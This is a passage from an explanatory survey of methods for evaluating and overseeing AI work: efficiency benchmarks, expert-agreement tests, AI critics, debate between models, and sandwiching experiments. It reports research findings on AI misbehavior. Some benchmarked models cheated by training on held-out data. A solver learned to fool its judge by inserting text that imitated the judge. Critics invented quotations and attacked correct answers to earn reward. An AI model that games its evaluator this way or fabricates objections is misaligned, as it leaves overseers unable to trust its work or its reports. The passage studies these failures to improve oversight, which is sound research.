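The main measure is how much processor time a participant needs to reach a given score. If the best expert reaches some score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It was probably more efficient than the experts, though by an uncertain amount, and a run cost about a thirtieth as much. Leading models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December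 2025. Their final scores, which don't account for processor time, have doubled only about every 15 months.

An evaluator could reach these conclusions without understanding why any of the experiments worked. But someone still had to choose a score that reflected what they wanted, keep the test data secret and look for cheating. An AI auditor examined every submission, and people confirmed the ones it flagged. In a third of the invalid submissions, the participant had broken the rules by training on data reserved for checking progress. The auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the newest leading models.

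Judging by results is also expensive and slow. The study tested 20 models, almost all of them six times on each task, so it could have used about 38,000 hours of processor time. A single run can last five days, even though the tasks were chosen to give quick feedback. Much important research, such as Folkman's work on tumors, has no quick result to measure. Sometimes a trial is impossible, as when a patient choosing between two surgeons' plans can't have both operations and compare them.

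Asking experts for their opinions is cheaper but limits what an evaluation can find. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses this approach to measure whether models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. The researchers discussed their disagreements, revised their scores and kept only the 92 pairs they felt strongly about. Estimated agreement between people was 77%, while the model Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time.

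This doesn't contradict *TasteVal*, because the models and tasks were different. But a model with better judgment than the experts would score well on *TasteVal*, because its experiments would work, and would lose a point on *TASTE* whenever it was right and the experts were wrong.

### Critics that point out flaws

A form of help that takes fewer resources is an AI critic that points out possible mistakes in the work. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI studied critiques of summaries in 2022, and Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, studied critiques of AI-written code in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews this work and reports that the critiques helped people find flaws in both, but that critics also invented problems. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also gave answers that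 were harder to criticize, so better models don't automatically make the evaluator's job easier.

False alarms matter mainly when the evaluator can't check them. Suppose a program has 100 parts, five of which have serious bugs, and a reviewer working alone would find two. A critic flags four of the five and also flags ten sound parts. A reviewer who can test all 14 warnings will find the four bugs and discard the false alarms. A reviewer who can't test them must either believe the critic and reject ten sound parts, or ignore it and find only two bugs. The most useful critique therefore gives the reviewer something to test, such as an input that makes the program crash.

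Elasky and colleagues tested this idea with AI models as judges. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. In one of the two setups compared, a critic based on the same model also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was right. The researchers scored these decisions from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to right and wrong answers so that a judge could not score well by approving everything.

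| Task | Model that answered and criticized | Judge | Problems each solved alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
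| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

In the three successful pairings, critics led judges to approve wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while judges rejected right answers about as often as before. A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

The gap in problem-solving ability between critic and judge does not explain which pairings succeeded. Among the programming pairs, the gap was widest between Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, and there the critic didn't help. Critics helped when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what they said. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critique to read. Five pairings are too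 few for a general rule, but the pattern suggests that a critic can make an evaluator check less without leaving it better informed.

Critics can also help during training, when a model has a reason to exploit the judge. Earlier experiments by Wen and colleagues raised the concern that training on approval could make wrong answers more convincing. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where a weaker AI model judged solutions to mathematics problems and a stronger model learned from its verdicts. The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them in training.

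Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting text that imitated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the other version, the model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy did not collapse. At its best, the solver got 74.7% of problems right with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the checker.

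The critic then introduced errors of its own. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, because the judge favored longer ones. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left little room to explain a subtle mistake. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions but learned to attack those too, because attacking earned more reward. With a weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped this judge, although the replies also became more aggressive.

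Kenton and colleagues think that, unless developers restrict the players, such training will probably lead them to exploit the judge. To use a critic safely, an evaluator must therefore be able to check at least some of its objections and notice when a long or confident one has little support.

### Debate between AI systems

If a single critic can mislead the judge, another system can argue against it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person decides between them. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly.

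In the best case, a debate reduces a huge question to one small enough for the judge to check. Suppose an AI system claims to have added up 1,000 numbers correctly, and its opponent disagrees. The judge has no time to do the sum.

1. The first system gives a separate total for each half of the list. The two must add up to its overall answer.
2. If that answer is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. The opponent picks one.
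3. The first system splits that half in the same way, and the opponent picks again.

After about ten rounds, they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to follow the splits and look up that number, but the opponent has to know where the mistake is. In many real arguments, even a skilled opponent may suspect that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments, and some have designed more complex forms of debate to deal with them.

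Early experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Many used long stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. According to the review in Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), short debates did not help judges in 2022. A 2023 study found that debate beat consultancy, and in 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that making AI debaters more persuasive improved the result.

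These successes may partly reflect the hidden text, since a debater could win by quoting a decisive passage the judge had never seen, without having to help the judge understand a difficult argument. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate without hidden information and found that it did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

Comparing debate with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in the experiments where judges did worse under consultancy, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A consultant free to choose its answer would usually mislead judges less, at least if it were honest.

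Stronger AI systems may also be harder to supervise in this way. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other games between an AI system and a weaker overseer. For a given difference in strength, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four games as the AI system became stronger.

Carro and colleagues ran a newer test with 507 people and no hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about each. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants first chose one statement from a pair. In the debate condition, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5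 and chose again.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Debate, one judge | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, group vote | 43% | 63% |
| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

Debate significantly improved people's answers, but a single judge was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the improvement may not have come from learning the truth. The debate group started at 41%, so a debate that left everyone confused and guessing would have raised its score to 50%, and that rise alone is more than half of the observed gain. The consultancy group started near 50%, so guessing would barely have changed its score. With roughly 100 people per condition, the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

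More confident answers were more likely to be correct. Among people who read a debate, including some who then discussed it in groups, 61% of all answers were correct, compared with 75% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of answers met that threshold, but an evaluator could accept those and send the rest to someone else. Voting produced the highest scores, and discussing the debate before answering again brought no further improvement.

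AI judges had mixed results. When the researchers did not give them false beliefs at the start, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could have been chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, a statistically significant drop. A judge that already answers most questions correctly has little room to improve, and each debate presents it with a well-argued case for a wrong answer. Developers who want to replace human judges with AI therefore need to test each AI judge with and without debate.

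### Testing non-experts with an AI assistant

Samuel Bowman and colleagues developed a way to test these methods in 2022, based on an earlier proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Non-experts try to answer difficult questions with help from an AI model but not from experts. The researchers then judge the non-experts' answers by comparing them with experts' answers. Researchers call this design *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

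The following invented scores show how the test works while experts are still ahead, and what happens when they aren't.

| | Experts ahead of the AI | AI ahead of the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 40% | 40% |
| AI alone | 60% | 95% |
| Non-experts with the AI | 75% | 95% |
| Experts | 90% | 90% |

In the middle column, the non-experts with the AI do better than either does alone, so they must have corrected some of the AI's mistakes. They close 70% of their gap with the experts. In the last column, they outscore the experts, but they could have done so by accepting everything the AI said. They would have to score above 95% to show that they were supervising it.

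The last column also assumes that someone knows the right answers. Leading models now outscore specialists on GPQA, but specialists wrote the answers used to score them. On a new problem with no known answer, an expert may not know whether the non-experts were right, and grading their answers against the expert's could mark a correct answer wrong.

Researchers can still run such tests when the correct answer can be established without an expert. They could ask people without advanced training to judge ordinary written proofs with help from a critic or a debate, then compare their verdicts with a formal check. A good result would show that the method works on mathematics beyond the judges' ability. It would be weaker evidence that the method works on policy proposals or long-term research plans, where no formal check can expose a persuasive but wrong argument. Kenton and colleagues similarly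 warn, about their own results, that AI judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones in fields without a clear right answer.
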